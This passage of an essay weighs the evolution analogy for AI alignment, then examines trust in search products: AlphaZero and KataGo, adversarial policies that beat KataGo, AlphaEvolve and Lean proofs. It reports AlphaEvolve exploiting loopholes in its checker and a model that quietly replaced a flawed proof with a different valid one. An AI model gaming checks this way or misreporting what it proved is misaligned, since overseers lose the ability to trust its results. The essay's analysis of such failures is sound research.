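Selection changes the top row but has hardly any direct influence on the middle one, because people don't genetically inherit what their ancestors learned, such as a language or a fondness for opera. Gradient descent changes the middle row directly at every step. If Pope is right that people learn most of their values, then selection could never adjust those values directly, while AI developers adjust the equivalent in their models all the time.

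Pope adds that nobody in the ancestral environment had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that made people care about it. He compares hoping for the right result to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when one can only shape its fuselage before take-off and doesn't know where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, should have some conception of human values while developers are still training it.

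Pope also argues that the move from the savanna to the supermarket differs from an AI's move from training to use. Developers train one system and then give it new inputs, whereas a new person grows up among supermarkets, eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to want more. He regards ancestral and modern humans as learners from separate training runs, so it is no surprise that they want different things after receiving different rewards. He advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but grants that this is hard, particularly since many training methods use a learned reward function that its makers do not fully understand.

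This argument holds as long as an AI's weights stay fixed after release, because the model then can't develop a preference for something it first encounters in use. But the agents that Sutton hopes to build would keep learning from experience, so they could develop new preferences, much as a child who grows up near an ice cream shop can develop a taste for ice cream.

Defenders of the analogy give a more general answer: our ancestors' experience never separated "nourishing" from "sweet and fatty", so selection could not separate them either. Developers who train a model on every case they can think of may still leave two such properties linked, and find out only when the model meets an option that was absent from training. Pope's advice covers bad actions that developers see and can recognise, but the maze agent never did anything wrong in training.

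### Culture and the speed of progress

Some writers also use the analogy to forecast how fast AI capability will grow. Human abilities changed slowly for a very long time and then advanced rapidly within a few thousand years. These writers expect AI capability to jump in the same way, too quickly for alignment methods to keep up. They call this a "sharp left turn".

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which selection makes one. According to Pope, most animals' learning is all lost when they die, but humans began to pass some of theirs on through culture. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

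AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computation into training one large model. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers don't do this, so they can ignore its safety record. He accepts that a fast take-off is possible by other routes, such as AI systems helping with AI research, but he expects people to be able to study those routes with experiments as they develop.

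Quintin Pope argues that once people understand the mechanism behind the human case and know that it does not apply to AI, they should stop citing evolution altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from precedent, and that sceptics do not apply it elsewhere. I think that Pope's inference is valid but that its premises are uncertain.

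 Someone who is only fairly confident that culture explains the whole jump should still give the precedent some weight.

### Whether fitness is a target at all

Other critics reject the word "misaligned" for humans. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a November 2023 reply to Soares linked under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, states the objection in its title. On this view, selection favours particular traits in particular places, such as thick fur in the cold or a sweet tooth where sugar is scarce, and fitness is how biologists add up the effects. Nobody was trying to make creatures that care about that total, so humans who care about other things don't depart from anyone's intention.

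The objection is right about purpose, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on it. The argument needs only a process that selects by one criterion and produces a mind that acts on another. The objection is a stronger challenge to the idea that humans missed their target by a wide margin. If selection favoured a sweet tooth, then people who love ice cream have exactly the trait it favoured.

How similar the two processes are also depends on unsettled questions about the brain. In a reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then runs within a lifetime. But he notes that another school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives such learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If genes specify much of what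 people want, selection shaped human wants more directly than Pope allows, and the analogy is closer.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues mathematically that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the slope of fitness, so natural selection is a far less efficient form of gradient descent. This similarity in how the two processes make changes does not answer Pope's objection, which concerns what they change.

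### The reply in the 2025 book's supplement

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that natural selection tunes a genome while gradient descent tunes every parameter, but they argue that this difference makes matters worse.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The instructions for building a brain had to fit in that space, so selection favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and the simplest way to build a creature that seems friendly may be to build one that is. Full instructions for when lying helps would have taken too many genes. A neural network can store far more. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times the size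 of the genome. It can store enormous numbers of patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that the same bottleneck, the pressure to compress a brain's design, favours mesa-optimisers, since a general search procedure takes less space to specify than a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets the weights directly and lacks that pressure. Without it, a trained network may be less likely to have real kindness, and also less likely to have a unified goal of its own. Pope doubts that the comparison supports either conclusion, because gradient descent is also strongly biased towards simple solutions.

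In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky also advise care with biological analogies, a warning that applies to their own favourite example, human evolution. They write that a second run of evolution from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not produce human values again. If the outcome depends so heavily on the details, the way humans turned out is a poor guide to what a quite different process will produce. They can fairly reply that unpredictability is their whole point, but then evidence about how predictable network training is should count for more than evidence about human evolution.

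Pope offers some evidence that similar training leads to similar networks. Researchers have joined parts of networks from separate training runs and found that they work together, and others trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights while adjusting only 40 numbers. But these results concern what networks represent, and two agents could represent the maze in the same way while one heads for doors and the other for red things.

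### How much one case can carry

Critics of the book mostly argue that it relies too heavily on the analogy. The AI company Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that Soares and Yudkowsky offer an analogy where they need a theory that data could refute. Mechanize has a commercial stake in the question, but a review in Lawfare also finds the central thesis unproven and says the book leaves open, among other questions, how difficult alignment is.

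Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that enough selection for a score must produce a mind that pursues that score. But they are only one case, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection produces a mind that pursues something else.

Pope thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective, so refutations of the opposite claim don't apply to him. He writes that language models predict text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to. He and Soares therefore disagree about what networks end up with instead. Pope expects tendencies close to the behaviour that developers rewarded, which people could largely foresee, while Soares expects strange correlates of that behaviour, which people could not foresee.

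The human taste for ice cream fits both expectations. It is easy to explain in hindsight: sugar was scarce, so humans evolved reward circuits that respond to it, and shops now sell ice cream that triggers those circuits. But an observer who knew all about those circuits in advance might have predicted a weakness for sweet, fatty food, and would probably not have guessed that people would want it frozen.

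Some critics of the book propose selective breeding as a closer comparison. Breeders inspect each generation and keep the friendly animals, much as AI developers test their models and change the training when they dislike the results. Natural selection has no one making such choices. Selective breeding is therefore closer to what developers do, but breeders also choose by behaviour, and they have never bred an animal that could understand their tests the way an AI model might.

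Developers can also repeat the experiment, which people who study human origins cannot do. They can paint half the doors in the training mazes blue, train the agent again and see where it goes. But they can only run this kind of test on features they think to vary, such as colour.

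## Chess and Go programs that learned by self-play

Programmers who work on chess and Go can repeat their experiments almost without limit. The rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and a lost game does no harm. The score also very closely measures what the programmers want, which is a program that wins. If people can come to rely on the products of a search in any field, they should be able to in chess and Go.

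### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches in the match. In three minutes it could search every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines further.

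A search like this has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached. Deep Blue scored positions by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns, most of which its engineers had created and tuned by hand. The value of a rook, for example, depended partly on whether an enemy pawn blocked its file (the column of squares where it stood), whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, and how near the file was to the centre. If a pawn on the rook's own side blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this refinement was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

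Sutton counts the match as a victory for search, but Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. According to their slides for the Hot Chips conference, its designers aimed to include a term for every evaluation idea in the chess books and for every known weakness of computer players. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation, adding features to deal with particular mistakes they had seen. Nobody could follow the roughly 20 billion positions the machine searched to choose a single move, but the engineers knew what each feature was for and could add another when the machine evaluated a position incorrectly.

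### Learning from self-play

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. Their program, AlphaZero, combines the two kinds of search by searching over moves while it plays and using gradient descent to search for better weights between games.

The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

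Before each move, the program tries out continuations in a series of playouts, each of which follows one line a little further than before and has the network assess the new position. The program needs a rule for choosing which line to follow. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the one in KataGo, his open Go program, which works much like AlphaZero. At each position, the playout follows the move with the highest priority:

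priority = V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

V is the average assessment of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and T is the total number of playouts for all moves from the same position.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. After 100 playouts, A has been tried 80 times, with an average value of 0.50, and B 4 times, with an average of 0.55. A's priority is then about 0.58 and B's is 0.77, so the next playout tries B. If B continues to do well, it may finish with 70 per cent of the playouts and A with 30 per cent, even though the network initially favoured A.

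The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated 0.2 for a side that went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with each move's share of the playouts, π. It is about 1.77 in the example, and would be 0.61 if the network had given B 70 per cent and A 30 per cent straight away. The last term keeps the weights, θ, small.

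The tree search looks ahead, so the move it chooses is usually better than the network's first guess. Training brings the network's guesses closer to the search's choices, and the next search starts from better guesses. A chess player who analyses her games at home improves in a similar way, because she starts to see moves at the board that she once had to work out.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games for AlphaZero and 64 to train its networks. Within four hours, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with a handwritten evaluation. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. During training, AlphaZero found and regularly played all 12 of the most common human openings.

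People supplied the rules of chess, the layout of the network, the tree search and the error formula. Training produced a large set of weights that took the place of the 8,000 patterns the Deep Blue team had written.

Other programmers built open-source programs on the same plan, including Leela Chess Zero for chess and Leela Zero for Go. Wu's KataGo, which also plays Go, started from random play and trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook had used for a comparable program. Most of this saving came from methods that would work in other games too, but some came from knowledge of Go. Wu gave the network information about a few standard tactics and also trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, so that it got feedback after a loss on which area it had misjudged. In two-day test runs, KataGo took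 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength without the handmade inputs and related shortcuts, and 1.65 times as long without the predictions of ownership and score.

### What researchers found inside the chess networks

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something about a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the activity in one layer of the network. If it predicts well, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues probed for many concepts at different layers and successive stages of training to chart which concepts the network represented, in which layers, and at what point in training.

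Researchers could read many human concepts accurately from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for resembling people. Many of these concepts became readable around when its opening play was developing fastest. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the charts show the concept of the bishop pair most clearly in the middle to late layers, very late in training. Deep Blue's engineers had programmed in a bonus for keeping both bishops, and AlphaZero learned the same idea without being given one.

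This is good evidence that a search of this kind need not produce something wholly alien. But a probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that the information affects its moves. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied whether Leela's network considers future moves when it chooses a move in a single pass, without tree search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats their analysis on other positions, they selected tactical puzzles with a single best line that a player could hardly judge without looking ahead. They then used activation patching, which meant copying the activity at one place in the network from a run on a different position and measuring how far this lowered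 the probability of the right move. Patching the activity at squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move.

So the network looks ahead in many tactical positions, even though nobody programmed it to. Jenner and colleagues could not say exactly how it does this. They also tested only one line of play at a time, which left open whether the network compares several, as a true search would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot from one position to another. This is fairly close to the inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described as a possibility in 2019, a connection that Jenner and colleagues also mention.

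Knowing about the look-ahead is not enough to predict Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead, so the network may play a different move even when the look-ahead finds the right line. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's main components with simplified versions that are easier to interpret. They traced recognisable tactical considerations in a detailed case study, but still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle, similarly concludes that the earlier chess work explains particular mechanisms rather than the whole method the network learned.

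Researchers have also tried to learn chess from a network. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that the human games lacked. They then used complex positions, selected using the network's training history, to extract candidate concepts from it without human labels. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions for these concepts and got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what the search found. However, a player can learn an idea from examples without being able to put it into words.

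### A trick that beats KataGo

Go players had used KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional, for training and analysis since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used search to look for a way to beat it. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when looking ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

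A game of Go ends when both players pass, and Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in force. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without tree search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The team could state this fault exactly, so they were able to fix it with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

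They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

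Without tree search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games against the adversary. Searching 4,096 positions a move makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, but it still lost 95.7 per cent of games at that setting, or 97.3 per cent without the rule about passing. When Wang and colleagues let it search 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The adversary was trained with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

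The adversary is a poor player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly in a game published on the project's *Human games* page.

People could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same method to beat the strong programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

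Such a weakness could survive millions of games of self-play because both players run on the same network. If that network misses the danger to a large ring, neither side tries to attack one, and no lost game corrects the mistake. Large rings are also rare in human games, so years of ordinary play were a weak test of how KataGo handles them. Real training stops well short of the unexploitable strategy that an idealised form of self-play would reach in theory.

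### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions where the trick was already under way as the starting points for some of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first. The old adversary soon stopped winning against new versions of KataGo. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of these versions, and it then won 47 per cent of games by using a slightly different ring.

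Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. For the second, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program judged whether a group was safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which can relate distant points directly.

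The table's results for the ring trick come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27 per cent figure. That figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI. The adversaries differ between programs.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any training against the trick | 4,096 | 97% |
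| KataGo before any training against the trick | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, with ring positions in its training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with the newest attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
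| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. When Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the program that had been through nine rounds, the adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Learning to resist a known attack also took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence in those nine rounds, which limits how many a developer can train against.

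Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and then rely on a recapture that the rules forbid because it would repeat an earlier position. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The attack worked even though KataGo's network has an input that marks such forbidden moves.

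### How far the explanation went

The best defense of KataGo is that people found its flaw and explained it. They can describe the trick in a sentence or two, use it themselves, and teach a novice to defend against it. Their description also let them predict that other programs would be vulnerable to it. Someone who only wants to avoid losing to the trick needs little more explanation than this.

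Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring of stones or broke it. The activity first clearly diverged at the 26th layer, in a few channels. Training KataGo against the ring trick changed the same channels in a similar way. This shows roughly where the fault lies, but not what those channels compute or why they fail on large rings.

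The cause is also uncertain. A transformer lost to the same attack, which suggests that the convolutional network was not the cause. Searching 512 positions a move, the transformer lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always plays a copy of itself has little incentive to explore. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

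They also found that the successive rings look much alike to people and are about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one may lose to the next. The program seems to have learned particular rings without the general idea of a ring, which amateurs pick up quickly. A study like McGrath's could easily miss this gap because researchers choose which concepts to probe for, and few people would have thought to check whether a champion Go program could recognise a ring before the adversary found the trick.

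KataGo's developer, David Wu, now calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", Scientific American reports. When Deep Blue misjudged a type of position, its engineers could write a new pattern for it. Wu could instead add examples to KataGo's training and then test it against a new adversary. In the May 2024 tests, the adversary still won more than half the games.

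## Algorithms and proofs found by search and checked by machine

KataGo's developers can test it on only a tiny share of the positions it could encounter, so the next adversary may find a weakness they missed. Some products of search, such as algorithms for multiplying matrices and mathematical proofs, are easier to rely on because one check covers every case. Computers now find both by search, and mathematicians have accepted some of the results before anyone could explain them well.

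### Proposers and checkers

In each of these searches, a proposer produces candidates, an automatic checker scores them, and the proposer then varies the best ones. Thompson's search for circuits used random mutation as the proposer. Newer systems use a neural network, whose proposals are more likely to work than random changes.

Google DeepMind built several such systems. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game, which it learned much as AlphaZero learned chess. AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with a processor's basic instructions and found faster ways to sort short lists. A programmer can test a routine that sorts three numbers on every possible ordering, because there are only 13, counting ties.

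FunSearch (2024) used a large language model to propose short programs. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), these programs constructed cap sets that beat the best known bounds, and FunSearch also found better rules of thumb for packing items into bins. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with no three in a line. In the eight-dimensional grid, each point has eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points among the 6,561 in this grid. To check it, a computer works out which third point would complete a line with each of the 130,816 pairs of points, and confirms that this point is not in the set. This check is quick, but the number of ways to choose 512 points from the grid has more than 700 digits.

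AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the approach to a much wider range of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it improves a population of programs through a loop modelled on natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and an evaluator, which is the code that scores candidates. A language model then rewrites parts of some of the better programs. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, AlphaEvolve compiles each new program, scores it, ranks it against the others, and returns only the best correct ones to the population.

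A search that keeps only its best candidate can easily get stuck, so AlphaEvolve can run several populations side by side. It can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one scores lower than the other.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. To get each number in the answer, you take a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiply their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and add up the results. For two 4 by 4 matrices, the answer has 16 numbers and each takes four multiplications, so the method taught in school needs 64.

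In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. Take two 2 by 2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method needs eight multiplications, but Strassen's needs only these seven:

p₁ = a(f − h)
p₂ = (a + b)h
p₃ = (c + d)e
p₄ = d(g − e)
p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The top left number of the answer should be ae + bg. Strassen's recipe for it is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆. Multiply out the brackets and you get

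(ae + ah + de + dh) + (dg − de) − (ah + bh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh) = ae + bg

because everything else cancels. The recipe for the top right number is p₁ + p₂, for the bottom left p₃ + p₄, and for the bottom right p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇, and anyone who remembers school algebra can check them in the same way. The letters can stand for any numbers at all, so four expansions cover every possible pair of 2 by 2 matrices.

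The letters in Strassen's recipe can also stand for smaller matrices, because the recipe never swaps the order of two factors. If you cut each 4 by 4 matrix into four 2 by 2 blocks, the recipe takes seven multiplications of blocks, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaTensor found a recipe with 47, but it only works in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve then found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which may include the square root of −1.

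People can check this recipe the same way they check Strassen's, though it is better to let a computer do the algebra. Each of the 16 numbers in the first matrix can be multiplied by each of the 16 in the second, which gives 256 products. Any of these could appear in any of the 16 numbers of the answer, so there are 4,096 coefficients to work out. The recipe is correct if the right 64 come out as 1 and the other 4,032 as 0.

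Saving one multiplication makes little difference by itself, but the savings add up when a program applies the recipe to blocks within blocks. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, Strassen's about 282 million, and a recipe with 48 about 255 million. AlphaEvolve's version used complex numbers, which is a drawback for multiplying ordinary numbers because each complex multiplication takes about three ordinary ones. In June 2025 the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a recipe that still takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. They could do this with algebra because they had every coefficient, but the coefficients don't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

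The number of multiplications is also only a rough guide to speed. This number grows roughly as the matrix's width to the power 2.81 with Strassen's method, and 2.79 with the 48-multiplication recipe. According to the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), an AI model at OpenAI has since produced a method claimed to lower this power to 2.25, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

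### Gaps in the checker

Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve's largest mathematical trial, applying it to 67 problems. According to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. It also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

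Georgiev and his co-authors also reported that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the checker. This could happen when a requirement had to hold everywhere but the checker tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the checker computes its value at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes the test despite breaking the rule. A finer grid would catch this function, but one that oscillates faster could still pass. To rule out all such functions, the checker would need to establish how far a function can fall between neighbouring points.

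*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months on this kind of work. They discovered many of the constraints on a valid solution only after the search had started, and they had to work out which constraints and scoring would lead it to valid solutions. The experts needed to understand the problem and the checker very well, but they could ignore how the language model came up with its proposals.

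### What a Lean proof guarantees

A proof written in English is harder to check than a matrix recipe because only an expert can judge it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that expert feedback led the company to consider at least five of its proofs likely correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

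Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. The proof has to contain every step, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) therefore proposes Lean as a partial remedy for the unreliability of language models. The model can make any number of bad attempts, as long as it eventually produces a proof that Lean accepts.

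A reader of a Lean proof still has to rule out two simple tricks. An author can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in the proof, or can add axioms. Someone who adds the axiom that 0 = 1 can prove anything. A program can check for both tricks automatically, and a Lean proof with neither leaves very little doubt that the formal statement is true.

A formal statement may not match the English claim it is meant to express. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accordingly uses careful review for new problems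 and automatic verification for solutions.

Experts do find mistakes in formal statements. In January 2026 someone claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, using a formal statement from a public collection. On Lean Zulip (2026), the forum for Lean's users, Tomas Skrivan wrote that he thought the statement was wrong. He pointed out that it gave each solution a time T that was a real number. Since real numbers are finite, the statement seems to require only that a flow stay smooth up to time T, whereas the actual problem is whether it stays smooth forever.

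Lean also does not check whether a result is new. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Finding them took about $2,000 of computation at the company's own prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

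### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether the speeds in a flow that starts smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) says that a system of AI agents found a flow that breaks down. Researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. They periodically used another AI program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the flow about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean proof.

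The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner as it speeds up. The theorem in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) is that, for any viscosity above zero, some smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion so that its top speed grows without limit as the time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time. It stays finite because the huge terms in the equations almost exactly cancel.

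The official Navier–Stokes problem can be settled in four ways, and OpenAI claims the two that allow an outside force. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who speak of the problem mean the versions without a force, which OpenAI's theorem doesn't address. So even with an official problem and a machine-checked proof, people need to read the theorem's statement to tell whether it answers their question.

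Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. It gave them much less reason to trust the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they contain different arguments. At one point the paper claims to control a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest results in Lean use m + 5, so they are weaker. At another point both the estimate and its proof differ.

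A much simpler example in the same article shows how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². Bastounis and his co-authors gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the model's proof might well have believed that the original was sound.

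An AI system that translates a proof in this way keeps revising its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the revised argument proves the theorem, not whether it matches the argument in the paper. This is the right test for whether the theorem is true, but it can miss errors in the paper's proof.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

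Mathematicians also wanted more from this problem than a yes or no. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on it, told NPR that a deeper understanding would probably yield new tools for studying complicated flows (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had gained little of that understanding from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of the four mathematicians who had tried out AlphaEvolve. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

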